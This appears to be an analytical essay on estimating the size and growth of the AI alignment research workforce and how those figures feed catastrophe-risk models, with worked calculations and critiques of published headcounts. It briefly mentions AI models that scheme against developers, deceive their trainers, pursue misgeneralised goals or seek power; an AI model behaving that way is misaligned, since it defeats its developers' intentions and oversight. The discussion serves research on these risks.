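# How projections of the alignment research workforce feed into estimates of AI catastrophe

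## Why a catastrophe model needs a count of researchers

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Some estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe are lower if people finish more of this work before very capable AI exists. A catastrophe model is an explicit calculation of that chance from stated inputs. If alignment work is one of the inputs, whoever builds the model has to specify how many people do the work, how fast their number grows and how long they have.

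The word "aligned" has a narrow and a broad use. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a system aligned, roughly, if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole. Failures of the narrow kind are easy to produce. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

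Most headcounts cover technical AI safety research, a wider field than alignment. Besides alignment, it includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile), evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and AI security. Someone who protects a company's models from theft is part of this field but may never work on alignment.

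Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the risk of catastrophe into six premises. The most relevant here is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a group that wants an aligned superintelligence has to work out both how to build one and how to align it, while a careless group only has to work out how to build one. In a race, the careless group may well finish first. Alignment research done in advance reduces the extra work. If too few people have done that research by the time companies can build such systems, the companies will still face the extra work and may be tempted to skip it.

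People who have thought hard about this argument disagree widely about how strong it is. Carlsmith put the probability of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it above 10%, according to *Loss of control*, a profile of the problem by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The researchers who reviewed his argument gave probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

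Some of that disagreement affects whether a headcount is worth having. A headcount matters if alignment is hard enough to need deliberate work but not so hard that the work fails. Extra researchers would change little if companies would solve alignment anyway because they want their products to be useful, or if, as some people believe, nothing short of halting AI development would help. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem and consider it unclear whether the current lines of research will be enough as systems improve. Anyone who draws a curve of risk falling with research is therefore assuming an answer to a question that the evidence leaves open.

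### From headcount to probability

The calculation runs in this order:

1. Take the number of researchers now.
2. Apply a growth rate, which is the percentage by which that number rises each year.
3. Pick an arrival date, the year in which, on the modeller's assumption, AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe exists. The gap between now and then is the time available.
4. Add up the cumulative effort, meaning all the researcher-years of alignment work up to the arrival date.
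5. Feed the cumulative effort into a response function, the rule by which the model turns effort into a lower probability of catastrophe.
6. Read off the probability.

The sum stops at the arrival date because many modellers assume the danger comes all at once. McAleese borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world is exposed to them (an asteroid strike, say), and step risks, which come with a single event. He treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, which would make any later research too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the danger is more spread out and could arise long after the first human-level system. If they are right, work done after the arrival date can still reduce the risk, and a single cut-off year is a simplification.

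McAleese's own estimate links years of alignment research directly to catastrophe risk, without an explicit count of researchers. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so the problem would take roughly fifty years to solve. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. The number of researchers affects how fast the risk falls, and he expects that number to rise, but he also expects easy discoveries to run out and later work to be more relevant than earlier work. He guesses that these influences combine to make the decline roughly linear. He may be right, but a reader who doubts this can't adjust the size of the workforce or its growth, because the estimate folds both into the one point a year. Adding a headcount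 to the model would let the reader change these assumptions directly.

### Researcher-years and doubling times

The unit for the count of researchers is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time for a year. Two people who each spend half their working time on alignment make one FTE. Official statisticians use the same idea. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* defines the measure as the time spent on research and development during one year of full-time work. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the number of research staff both in FTEs and as head counts, which it compiles from national surveys and administrative registers.

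There is no such register of alignment researchers. The usual substitute is an organisation count, a headcount made by listing organisations and estimating how many researchers each employs. Its quality depends on how complete the list is and how good the estimates are.

One FTE working for one year produces one researcher-year, so 100 people working full time for three years produce 300 researcher-years, as do 300 people working full time for one year. Treating these two cases as equal is an assumption. McAleese expects more researchers to speed up the work because they can take on separate subproblems at the same time, though he allows that output per person may fall as a field grows. Some work also has to wait for other work, so 300 people with one year cannot build on each other's results the way 100 people with three years can.

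Growth is exponential when the number of researchers rises by the same percentage each year, so that the yearly increase itself keeps getting larger. Take 100 researchers and a growth rate of 21%. After one year there are 121, after two years 146, after three 177 and after four 214. The general formula is

N(t) = N(0) × (1 + g)^t

where N(0) is the starting number, g the growth rate as a decimal and t the number of years. The doubling time follows from setting the growth factor equal to 2:

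doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) = 0.693 / 0.191 ≈ 3.6 years

A field growing at 21% a year doubles about every 3.6 years, whatever its starting size. But the growth rate could change. Funding could run out, or there could be a late surge, a sharp rise in alignment effort shortly before the arrival date, perhaps because alarming results draw engineers from other work. A constant growth rate accounts for neither possibility.

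### How the arrival date moves the answer

Because the workforce keeps growing, most of the research effort in any long period comes near its end, so the risk estimate depends heavily on when dangerous AI arrives. Two hypothetical forecasters agree that there are 100 alignment researchers this year, that the number grows by 21% a year, and that AI arriving today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. They also agree on a response function in which every 100 further researcher-years lower the risk by one percentage point. One expects dangerous AI in five years and the other in ten. These numbers are invented, and the 50% already accounts for past research, so only new research lowers it.

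The workforce in the first five years is 100, 121, 146, 177 and 214 researchers, a total of about 759 researcher-years. Over ten years the total is about 2,727, or 3.6 times as much effort in twice the time. The last column of the table applies McAleese's rule of one point per calendar year to the same starting risk.

| Years until arrival | New researcher-years | Risk at one point per 100 researcher-years | Risk at one point per calendar year |
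|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 759 | 42% | 45% |
| 10 | 2,727 | 23% | 40% |

The forecasters disagree only about the arrival date, but their estimates end up about 20 percentage points apart. Under the calendar-year rule, the same disagreement produces a gap of five points. Both rules subtract exactly one point in the first year. They diverge afterwards because only the other rule credits the growing workforce. The calendar-year rule implies that each researcher achieves less and less, so that by the tenth year 556 people would produce the same one-point reduction that 100 people produced in the first.

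Neither rule deserves much trust over long periods. The researcher-year rule brings the risk to zero in the thirteenth year, which is hard to believe of any problem that experts call open. The calendar-year rule gives more cautious estimates, but it rests on a guess that several influences cancel out. The comparison does show that the effect of the arrival date depends on the growth rate and the response function, so a modeller cannot settle one of the three while leaving the others vague.

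Forecasters differ over dates by this much and more. The forecasts that McAleese collected in 2022 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to the 2060s. Three years later, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that many researchers and decision-makers expected it within ten years. As the chain implies, 80,000 Hours concludes that the risk is probably higher if powerful AI is closer, since there may be less time to solve the problems.

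A serious objection is that progress in alignment may depend mostly on progress in AI itself, because researchers need capable systems to study and because such systems could eventually do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the better arguments for racing ahead, but they argue that racing would damage the prospects of safety research. If the objection is sound, a researcher-year spent on today's systems contributes less than one spent on the last generation before the dangerous one, and a delay in AI development also delays alignment. Simply adding up researcher-years then overstates the benefit of extra time. McAleese points out that each added year also leaves the world exposed to other dangers, including engineered pathogens, that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. Those dangers belong in an estimate of total risk, but not in an estimate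 of how the number of researchers affects the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Counts made to show neglect

Many of the available headcounts come from people arguing that hardly anyone works on the problem. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* puts the number working on the most important challenges from AI at only a few thousand, far fewer than work on other world problems. A rough count is enough for this argument, which holds whether the plane has 200 seats or 400.

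Career advisers at 80,000 Hours compare causes with a scoring scheme, set out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, that measures neglect by the people or dollars already going into a problem. The scale is logarithmic, with a tenfold difference in resources worth two points, so a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8, one with 1,000 scores 6, and one with 10,000 scores 4. In its *Loss of control* profile, 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people, but suspects that it is too low and guesses that the number is a few thousand. Moving from 1,100 to 3,000 changes the neglect score by less than one point. But multiplying the workforce in the invented example by the same factor, with the response function unchanged, lowers the risk at five years from 42% to 29%.

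A modeller can avoid part of this problem by fitting the response function to whichever count is available. If the model assumes that the present workforce, whatever its size, lowers the risk by one point a year, then 1,100 and 3,000 give the same answer. The growth rate still has to be right, though, so counts from different years must cover the same kinds of people. 80,000 Hours also gives its own estimate for 2022, about 300 people. Either that figure or the 1,100 is enough to show that the field is small, but treating them as measures of the same thing implies growth of 54% a year and a doubling time of 1.6 years, less than half the doubling time at 21% growth. That growth may be partly real and partly the result of different people compiling different lists.

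Headcounts used to measure how neglected a problem is can also leave people out on purpose. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort, by people consciously working on the problem, and ignores work in neighbouring fields that happens to help. Its framework corrects for this omission with a separate solvability score, which estimates how much of the problem a doubling of direct effort would solve. A catastrophe model that takes only the headcount loses that correction, unless its response function allows for the missing people.

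To turn counts of researchers into a forecast, a modeller first decides who qualifies as a researcher and checks what the published counts include. The modeller then derives a growth rate from comparable counts, checks it against the papers the field publishes, and asks whether the money, training and jobs behind the growth will last. The final steps are to add up the research effort to the arrival date, allow for a late surge or for AI systems that do the research themselves, and choose a response function to turn the total into a probability of catastrophe.

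## Counting the researchers: who is included and what the counts found

Stephen McAleese, whose guess of one percentage point a year came up earlier, has also made the two most detailed headcounts of the field, in 2022 and September 2025. Both are organisation counts. The method is easier to learn from the 2022 count, because he gave a range for every entry and listed the kinds of evidence he used. The 2025 count is larger. Its total of 1,100 matches the figure 80,000 Hours cites, but only about 600 of those people do technical work.

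### Making an organisation count

In 2022 McAleese counted the people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, leaving out those who research self-driving cars or biased algorithms. He called them all researchers, whether their job title was scientist, engineer or analyst. He separated technical research, such as machine learning experiments and conceptual work on alignment, from non-technical research on policy and governance. A model of how alignment research lowers risk needs only the technical figure.

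McAleese found 21 organisations and groups doing technical work, from companies such as DeepMind down to single professors and their students. To estimate how many people worked at each, he considered a staff page naming every researcher the most reliable source and LinkedIn the least, with asking people who worked there and counting publication authors in between. For DeepMind, he counted the distinct authors listed on papers tagged as safety research, while for OpenAI he decided himself which papers were about safety. Counting authors gives someone who spent a month on one paper the same weight as someone who did nothing else all year, and it misses anyone who published nothing.

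Some alignment researchers don't belong to any organisation on such a list. McAleese covered them with a row called "other", which he filled from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. The row has 80 people, including independent researchers, participants in training programmes and students writing theses on AI safety. It is the largest entry in the table, at 29% of the total.

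It also caused the worst double counting. A reader checked eight of the forum's leading authors that year and found that four or five already worked at organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months and rebuilt the row by hand. An organisation count needs this check for double counting wherever two entries could include the same person, such as when a professor advises a nonprofit or a trainee works in a university lab.

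The last step is to attach ranges. McAleese gave each entry a 95% interval, so that DeepMind, for example, has 20 researchers with a range of 5 to 60. His total is 277 technical researchers with a range of 99 to 558, which he rounded to 300. He got the ends of that range by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. This gives too wide an interval unless every entry is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the distances between each central estimate and its bounds would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

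lower end = 277 − √(65² + 20² + 15² + …) ≈ 203

upper end = 277 + √(70² + 25² + 40² + …) ≈ 374

The errors are probably not independent, since one person made all the guesses using the same definition and methods. A fair range lies somewhere between the two. Neither range accounts for organisations he missed, so he warned that the true figure could be higher.

His non-technical figure, 86, is less reliable. One reader argued for about 55, mainly because several of the listed policy institutes work mostly on other things. McAleese lowered some entries and removed two organisations that turned out to have no full-time researchers.

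### Figures from before the 2022 count

Earlier figures are rougher still, and several seem to be passing remarks not based on a list of researchers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2022 that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 in total, up from about 30 in 2017. He later explained that he had made this estimate off the top of his head and missed the latest year of growth. He revised it to 300, which he thought more likely to be too high than too low. An article in the news outlet Vox put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 50 in 2020. A presentation put the number working on technical alignment at fewer than 100 in 2021. Two other estimates from 2022 were 150 and between 100 and 200.

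Using a database called AI Watch, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. McAleese's comparable total, which includes non-technical researchers, was 363, so the apparent match between 80,000 Hours' 300 and his 277 technical researchers is partly luck.

The people who produced the figures of 30, 50, under 100 and 300 were counting different groups, so the figures shouldn't be read as a time series. The definition can matter more than the year. In 2021, when the presentation counted fewer than 100 people on technical alignment, about 450 committed members of the effective altruism movement were working on AI safety in some way. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many have concluded that AI risk is a priority.) The early figures do show that the field was tiny, but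 not much more than that.

### The 2025 count

By September 2025, McAleese had listed 70 technical organisations and estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Two versions of his table exist. One has 620 FTEs at technical organisations that were still active and 489 at non-technical ones, and the other has 604 and 500. The difference doesn't matter for a projection, but it explains why people quote different numbers for the same count. The entries discussed below come from the version with 620.

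McAleese found the organisations through Google searches, Gemini Deep Research (an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports), and data shared by Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS. He then visited each organisation's website himself and looked at its team page, LinkedIn, what it had published and who was involved. He described the number he gave for each organisation as an intuitive guess. Unlike in 2022, he gave no ranges, although the method was no more exact.

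The scope also changed between the counts. The 2025 list covers AI security, interpretability and evaluations as well as alignment, and McAleese confirmed to a reader that it includes work against misuse as well as misalignment. Evaluation groups account for 100 of the 620 FTEs, half of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Security companies add 21 and the forecasting group Epoch AI adds 5. Some of these people plainly do alignment research, such as the 19 at Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. The case for counting staff at a company that sells protection against attacks on chatbots as alignment researchers is weaker.

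The 2025 table also drops the "other" row. It lists two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but makes no general allowance for independent researchers and students. Without that allowance, the 2022 count would have been 197 instead of 277, so dividing 620 by 277 to get a growth rate compares two different populations.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

The entries for the large AI companies surprised readers most. McAleese listed 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, 90 in total. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another asked how he got such small numbers. McAleese replied that he had based his estimates on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates might be too low,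 because the companies had grown quickly and many of their staff work on safety some of the time.

OpenAI's entry is the hardest to defend. It fell from 20 in 2022 to 15 in 2025, while the company grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. Some well-known safety researchers left, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of work in the field, names 17 people in connection with safety at OpenAI, and the list is only a selection. Some of the 17 may not be full-time safety researchers, but since a partial list already exceeds 15, the entry is probably too low.

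Arb Research also estimates that safety staff make up under 5% of the workforce at Anthropic, under 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. These are upper limits, so they are consistent with much lower counts. At a company of 3,000 people, the 3% limit is 90 safety staff, which is six times McAleese's figure for OpenAI.

No full organisation count for 2026 seems to have appeared. The closest is a rough estimate of company staffing in Olson's March 2026 column. She counted 373 people, or 3.4% of staff, including roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

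| Company | McAleese, 2022 (range) | McAleese, 2025 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | under 5% of staff |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | more than 40; under 3% of staff |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | under 3% of staff; roughly 200 people in 2026 |

The tally of 373 is about four times the 90 that McAleese had listed six months earlier. Hiring can't explain most of the difference. The two counts probably cover different jobs, since a newspaper tally of safety roles can include people who handle abuse reports, write usage policies or attack models to find weaknesses. At Anthropic, for example, Arb Research lists 13 safety teams, including interpretability, control and alignment evaluations, but also trust and safety, societal impacts and model welfare. A count might include anywhere from half of these teams to all of them, depending on how strictly it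 defines safety work.

The companies could resolve this uncertainty by publishing their own staff figures, with job descriptions. Until they do, the company entries are probably the weakest part of any count, and they cover the people who work closest to the most capable systems.

### Academics, Chinese institutes and trainees

The most basic objection to the 2025 count came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organisations, a useful figure but a different one from the number working on AI safety. A great deal of technical safety research happens in university departments that don't call it AI safety. He granted that the method also overcounts, since not everyone at a safety organisation does safety work, but he expected the undercount to be larger.

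McAleese agreed and said he was using the one number as a proxy for the other. He gave the example of a researcher who considers herself a language model specialist and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count excludes her, and he said he might add an "other" category for people like her. The critic added that some academics work on safety more or less full time but don't call it that.

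The critic, as an insider, could check one entry directly. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTEs, down from 25 in the 2022 entry. The critic estimated 18, which would make McAleese's guess low by almost half. One correction is weak evidence about the other 69 entries, but only this kind of check can show readers how good the guesses are.

The critic also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety institutes, such as a Beijing laboratory devoted to "safe AI and superalignment". The technical table has one entry from China, a group of 10 at Peking University. Arb Research thinks academic safety work in China is growing. University programmes in "responsible AI" might or might not qualify, and the critic suggested that McAleese publish the rules he used to decide such cases. Another reader thought that dozens of organisations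 doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese replied that he hadn't come across the ones this reader named and would add them.

Another critic reached a similar conclusion after noticing that McAleese's second count gave higher figures for past years than his first. The critic suggested that he was still missing people and that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, or 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs. This argument depends on the accuracy of the figures for past years, which McAleese reconstructed from founding dates rather than old staff lists.

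Overcounts are easier to find in the non-technical table. Someone who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that its entry of 25 covers a broad range of ethics and humanities research, of which perhaps a quarter concerns the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese had guessed what fraction of each institute's staff to include and accepted that he had sometimes guessed too high. These errors don't affect a model of alignment research that starts from the technical count of 600 rather than the total of 1,100.

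Training programmes are hard to count. The technical table includes 20 FTEs at MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mostly provide training, office space or both. With two smaller entries of the same kind, the total is 58 FTEs. Staff at these organisations may do little research themselves, while their trainees do a lot, but only for a few months each. One estimate from April 2026 is that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships this year. If the average fellowship involved three months of full-time research, each fellow would count as a quarter of an FTE, and together they would make 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as the whole 2025 count. A beginner's first project shouldn't count as much as a quarter of an experienced researcher's year, but trainees shouldn't be left out altogether either. The published tables don't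 make clear to what extent they include trainees.

One simple mistake is that the table lists Apart Research, a group that runs research sprints and fellowships, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked whether the rows stood for core staff and volunteers, McAleese said that it was an error and that he would remove the duplicate. The total falls to 610 if the correct figure is 40, or to 580 if it is 10.

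### Counting by research agenda

Another way to count researchers is to estimate how many work on each kind of research, as Arb Research did for the year to November 2025. Its review gives a definite number or range for 63 research agendas, such as 10 to 50 FTEs for removing dangerous knowledge from models and 100 to 200 for reverse engineering their internal workings. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Like McAleese's table, the review leaves out policy work, but it doesn't depend on a list of organisations, so academics who publish on alignment are more likely to be counted.

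Arb Research does not add up its figures, but they sum to between 1,140 and 2,870 FTEs if each "100+" is taken as 100. That is roughly two to five times McAleese's total of 620, but it counts many people more than once. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same person can appear under several agendas. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, appears under five. Two of the interpretability agendas have the same list of names and the same range, 30 to 60. If the average researcher appears under two agendas, the sum falls to between 570 and 1,435, and if under three, to between 380 and 960. Both ranges include McAleese's total. The two counts are therefore compatible, but they can't confirm each other because nobody has measured the overlap.

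The individual ranges are also wide. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), gave 1 to 10 FTEs for Alex Altair's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals. Altair responded with a figure of 2, averaged over the year. The range included his figure but was too wide to be informative. McAleese's 2025 table lists 5 FTEs for the same group, which may reflect growth or be another guess.

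The most important number in the review is Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a trained model until its outputs are what the developer wants. Most of these people are on AI companies' post-training teams, which turn raw language models into usable assistants. McAleese's company entries are far too small to include them, and adding them would nearly double his count.

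Post-training staff have a strong claim to be counted under the first half of the definition of alignment, because their job is to make AI systems do what developers and users intend. It is less clear that they belong under the second half, which extends to systems more capable than people. According to Arb Research, expecting iterative alignment to be enough requires believing, roughly, that progress will be smooth, that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than good behaviour, and that models won't learn to deceive their trainers without warning. A modeller who accepts those assumptions should count post-training staff as alignment researchers, but one who rejects them should leave most of these staff out, because their work would then improve products without doing much to prevent catastrophe.

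So a modeller has to choose a headcount that matches their assumptions about how hard alignment is. Combining a count that includes post-training teams with a response function worked out for a few hundred specialists would be a mistake, because it would count 500 extra people as doing a kind of research they don't do.

### How far the choices move the total

The table shows what happens to the 620 under different choices. Each line stands alone.

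| Choice | Change to 620 |
|---|---|
| Delete one of the two Apart Research entries | −10 or −40 |
| Leave out evaluation, security and forecasting groups | −126 |
| Leave out training programmes and shared workspaces | −58 |
| Use the insider's figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI | +8 |
| Restore the 2022 allowance for independent researchers and students | +80 |
| Use Olson's 2026 tally for the companies | +283 |
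| Include post-training teams | more than +500 |

Making all the deductions, with the larger one for Apart Research, gives a total of 396. Deleting only the smaller Apart entry and making all the additions except the post-training teams gives 981. Including those teams brings the total to around 1,500, though some of their members may already be in Olson's tally. None of these figures allows for academics and Chinese institutes missing from the list, so the upper ones could well be higher.

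A sensible starting point for a projection is 600 technical FTEs in 2025, with a range of perhaps 400 to 1,000 on a definition that leaves out post-training. The lower end deserves less weight than the upper because most people who knew a particular technical entry first-hand, or thought they did, considered it too low, and because the deductions depend on a narrow view of alignment that many in the field would reject. But the people who comment on a list are often those whose colleagues are missing from it, which may bias their comments toward higher counts.

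Figures also change as people copy them. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* has a citation for a figure of roughly 2,000 to 3,500 people working full time on AI safety research in 2025. According to the wiki's own automated check, the source refers to a few thousand people working on major AI risks, not all of whom focus on AI that seeks power. A reader who meets a headcount in an article or a model can ask the following questions before using it:

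- Does the number cover technical research only, or policy and advocacy as well?
- Which kinds of technical work qualify, and are post-training teams among them?
- Is it a count of people, of authors or of full-time equivalents? If it is the last, how did the compiler treat someone who spends a day a week on safety?
- Are students and trainees in it, and for how much of the year?
- Where did the company figures come from?
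- Has anyone who works at the listed organisations checked the entries?
- Is it a new count, or an old one with a new date?

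## Deriving a growth rate from the counts

Nobody recorded the size of the field each year, and McAleese's two counts are three years apart. To fill the gaps, he estimated past sizes from each organisation's founding year and current number of researchers. His 2022 estimates gave growth of 28% a year, and his 2025 estimates, which used a different rule, gave 21%.

Modellers tend to copy one of these two rates. Both depend heavily on the rule and the years it covers, and the 2025 table can yield rates from 15% to 67% a year.

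### Two rules for filling in the past

In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation's staff had risen in a straight line, from zero in the year it was founded to its present number. If an organisation founded in year f has N researchers in year T, the straight-line rule puts its size in an earlier year t at

n(t) = N × (t − f) / (T − f)

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a simpler rule, which assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, so n(t) = N in every year from f onwards.

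The two rules can give very different answers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has 40 FTEs in the 2025 table. For 2022, the straight-line rule gives it 10 FTEs and the constant rule gives it 40. In 2022, McAleese put the number of Anthropic's researchers at 15.

Both rules start from the current headcount and differ only in their estimates for earlier years. The straight-line rule gives lower estimates for those years, so it produces faster growth. The constant rule assumes that no organisation grows, so the field expands only when a new one opens. If Anthropic hired another 100 safety researchers tomorrow, the next reconstruction under that rule would add them to every year back to 2021.

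McAleese accepts that the constant rule overstates the early years. One reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, while the graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and gave the example of Google DeepMind, whose 30 present-day safety researchers appear on the graph from 2010, the year the company was founded. He suggested that a line rising from one person might be more realistic, though it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

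### Working out the size of the field in 2020

The table below applies both rules to the version of the 2025 table with 620 active FTEs. It includes only organisations founded by 2020. The straight line ends in 2024 for the two that McAleese lists as closing that year.

| Founded | Organisations | FTEs (constant rule) | Fraction of the line covered by 2020 | FTEs (straight-line rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
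| 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (closed 2024) | 10 | 20/24 | 8.3 |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute (closed 2024) | 10 | 15/19 | 7.9 |
| 2010 | Google DeepMind | 30 | 10/15 | 20.0 |
| 2011 | Roman Yampolskiy | 1 | 9/14 | 0.6 |
| 2014 | GoodAI | 5 | 6/11 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | OpenAI and four smaller groups | 52 | 4/9 | 23.1 |
| 2017 | CORAL | 2 | 3/8 | 0.8 |
| 2018 | Stanford Center for AI Safety and one university group | 24 | 2/7 | 6.9 |
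| 2020 | Eleuther AI and two university groups | 20 | 0 | 0.0 |
| | **Total** | **154** | | **70.3** |

The annual growth rate between two years is the ratio of the totals, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. From 2020 to 2025:

- constant rule: (620 / 154)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 32%
- straight-line rule: (620 / 70)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 55%
- the figure of 50 that Vox published in 2020: (620 / 50)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 65%

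The rows for active organisations add up to 624, not 620, but using 624 changes none of these rates by more than a percentage point. The starting point of the line matters a little more. In 2022 McAleese wrote that his rule started from zero, but in 2025 he described it as starting from one person. Starting from one raises the 2020 total to about 80 and lowers the growth rate to 51%.

The figure of 50 is at least as uncertain as the reconstructions. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, lists several overlapping groups. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, and the author knew of 37 who worked full time. A review of research from 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. Not all of them worked on safety full time, but the field was so small that starting from 110 instead of 50 would lower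 the estimated growth rate from 65% a year to 41%.

People also made estimates for other years, which allow a rough test of the two rules.

| Year | Constant rule | Straight-line rule | What people counted or remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 22 | at most 30 |
| 2018 | 134 | 44 | 37, plus the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 38 part-timers |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | about 50 |
| 2022 | 406 | 132 | 197 at listed organisations, 277 in total |

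The constant rule is too high in every year, usually by a factor of two or more. The straight-line rule is close to the other figures up to 2020 but too low for 2022, probably because many organisations founded in 2021 and 2022 hired most of their staff quickly. Some of the other figures are based on a narrower definition of safety research than McAleese's in 2025, which may explain part of the constant rule's excess. Even so, the straight-line rule is the better guide to the years before 2021.

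### Why the fitted curve gives 21%

McAleese's 21% comes from an exponential curve he fitted to the constant-rule figures for 2010 to 2025. The curve has a single growth rate for all fifteen years, but annual growth in the figures was about 2% from 2010 to 2015, 22% from 2015 to 2020, 62% from 2020 to 2022 and 15% from 2022 to 2025.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the sixteen yearly figures reproduces the 21%, but the fit is poor in places. For 2020 it gives about 220 FTEs, while the constant rule gives 154 and the real number was probably lower still. The rate also depends on the first year included, rising to 27% for 2015 to 2025 and 32% for 2020 to 2025. There is no strong reason to begin in 2010, when the reconstruction contains three organisations and wrongly places 30 of its 50 researchers at DeepMind.

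The change of rule is enough to explain the drop from 28% in the first analysis to 21% in the second, so the drop need not mean that growth slowed. Comparing 2010 with 2025 in the newer table gives annual growth of 18% under the constant rule and 35% under the straight-line rule.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of technical organisations, which grew by 24% a year. That is faster than the growth in FTEs because the newer organisations on his list are smaller on average than the oldest ones. A modeller who needs researcher-years should use the FTE rate.

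### Growth since 2022

Growth since 2022 matters most for a projection, but estimates of it differ. The constant rule gives (620 / 406)^(1/3) − 1, or about 15% a year. The straight-line rule gives about 67%, but it understates the 2022 count. McAleese's two published counts can be compared without either rule. His rounded totals of 300 and 600 imply growth of 26% a year, and the unrounded 277 and 620 imply 31%.

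The 15% growth rate is probably too low because the constant rule misses hiring at existing organisations. The rule also makes growth in recent years look slow, because it counts everyone at an organisation founded in 2021 as if they had joined that year, while an organisation founded last year still has few people. A reader noticed that the curves seemed to be levelling off and asked whether an S-curve, in which growth slows towards a ceiling, would fit better than an exponential. McAleese replied that the count dated from September, so it missed organisations founded later in 2025.

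The missing months of 2025 can explain only a little of the slowdown. The table has five organisations founded in 2025, with 24 FTEs between them. If new ones kept appearing at the same pace until December, they would add about 8 more FTEs. New groups also take time to hire and to become known to someone compiling a list, and this delay probably matters more. We can't yet tell from the data whether the slowdown is real or an effect of the delay.

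The rate from the two published counts has the opposite problem, because McAleese found more organisations the second time. The corrected 2025 table, which replaces the two Apart Research rows with a single entry of 30, lists 604 active FTEs. The 2022 table lists 197, excluding its row for independent researchers and students.

| Organisations | FTEs in 2022 count | FTEs in 2025 count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
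| On the 2022 list | 197 | 223 | +26 |
| Founded by 2022 but not on the 2022 list | not counted | 143 | +143 |
| New to the list and founded since 2022 | – | 238 | +238 |
| **Total** | **197** | **604** | **+407** |

The organisations that McAleese listed in 2022 account for very little of the increase. Apart Research went from 4 to 30, and the others together stayed at 193 because closures and lower estimates elsewhere offset Anthropic's gain of 25.

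The 143 FTEs in the second row are harder to interpret. By McAleese's dates, organisations such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety already existed in 2022, so at least some of their researchers were late additions to the list and not new to the field. If all these organisations were already at their present size, the 2022 total should have been 340 and growth was 21% a year. If none of them had any safety researchers yet, growth was 45%. If they were at half their present size, it was 31%. Some of the organisations, such as MATS, are also on the list because McAleese used broader criteria in 2025.

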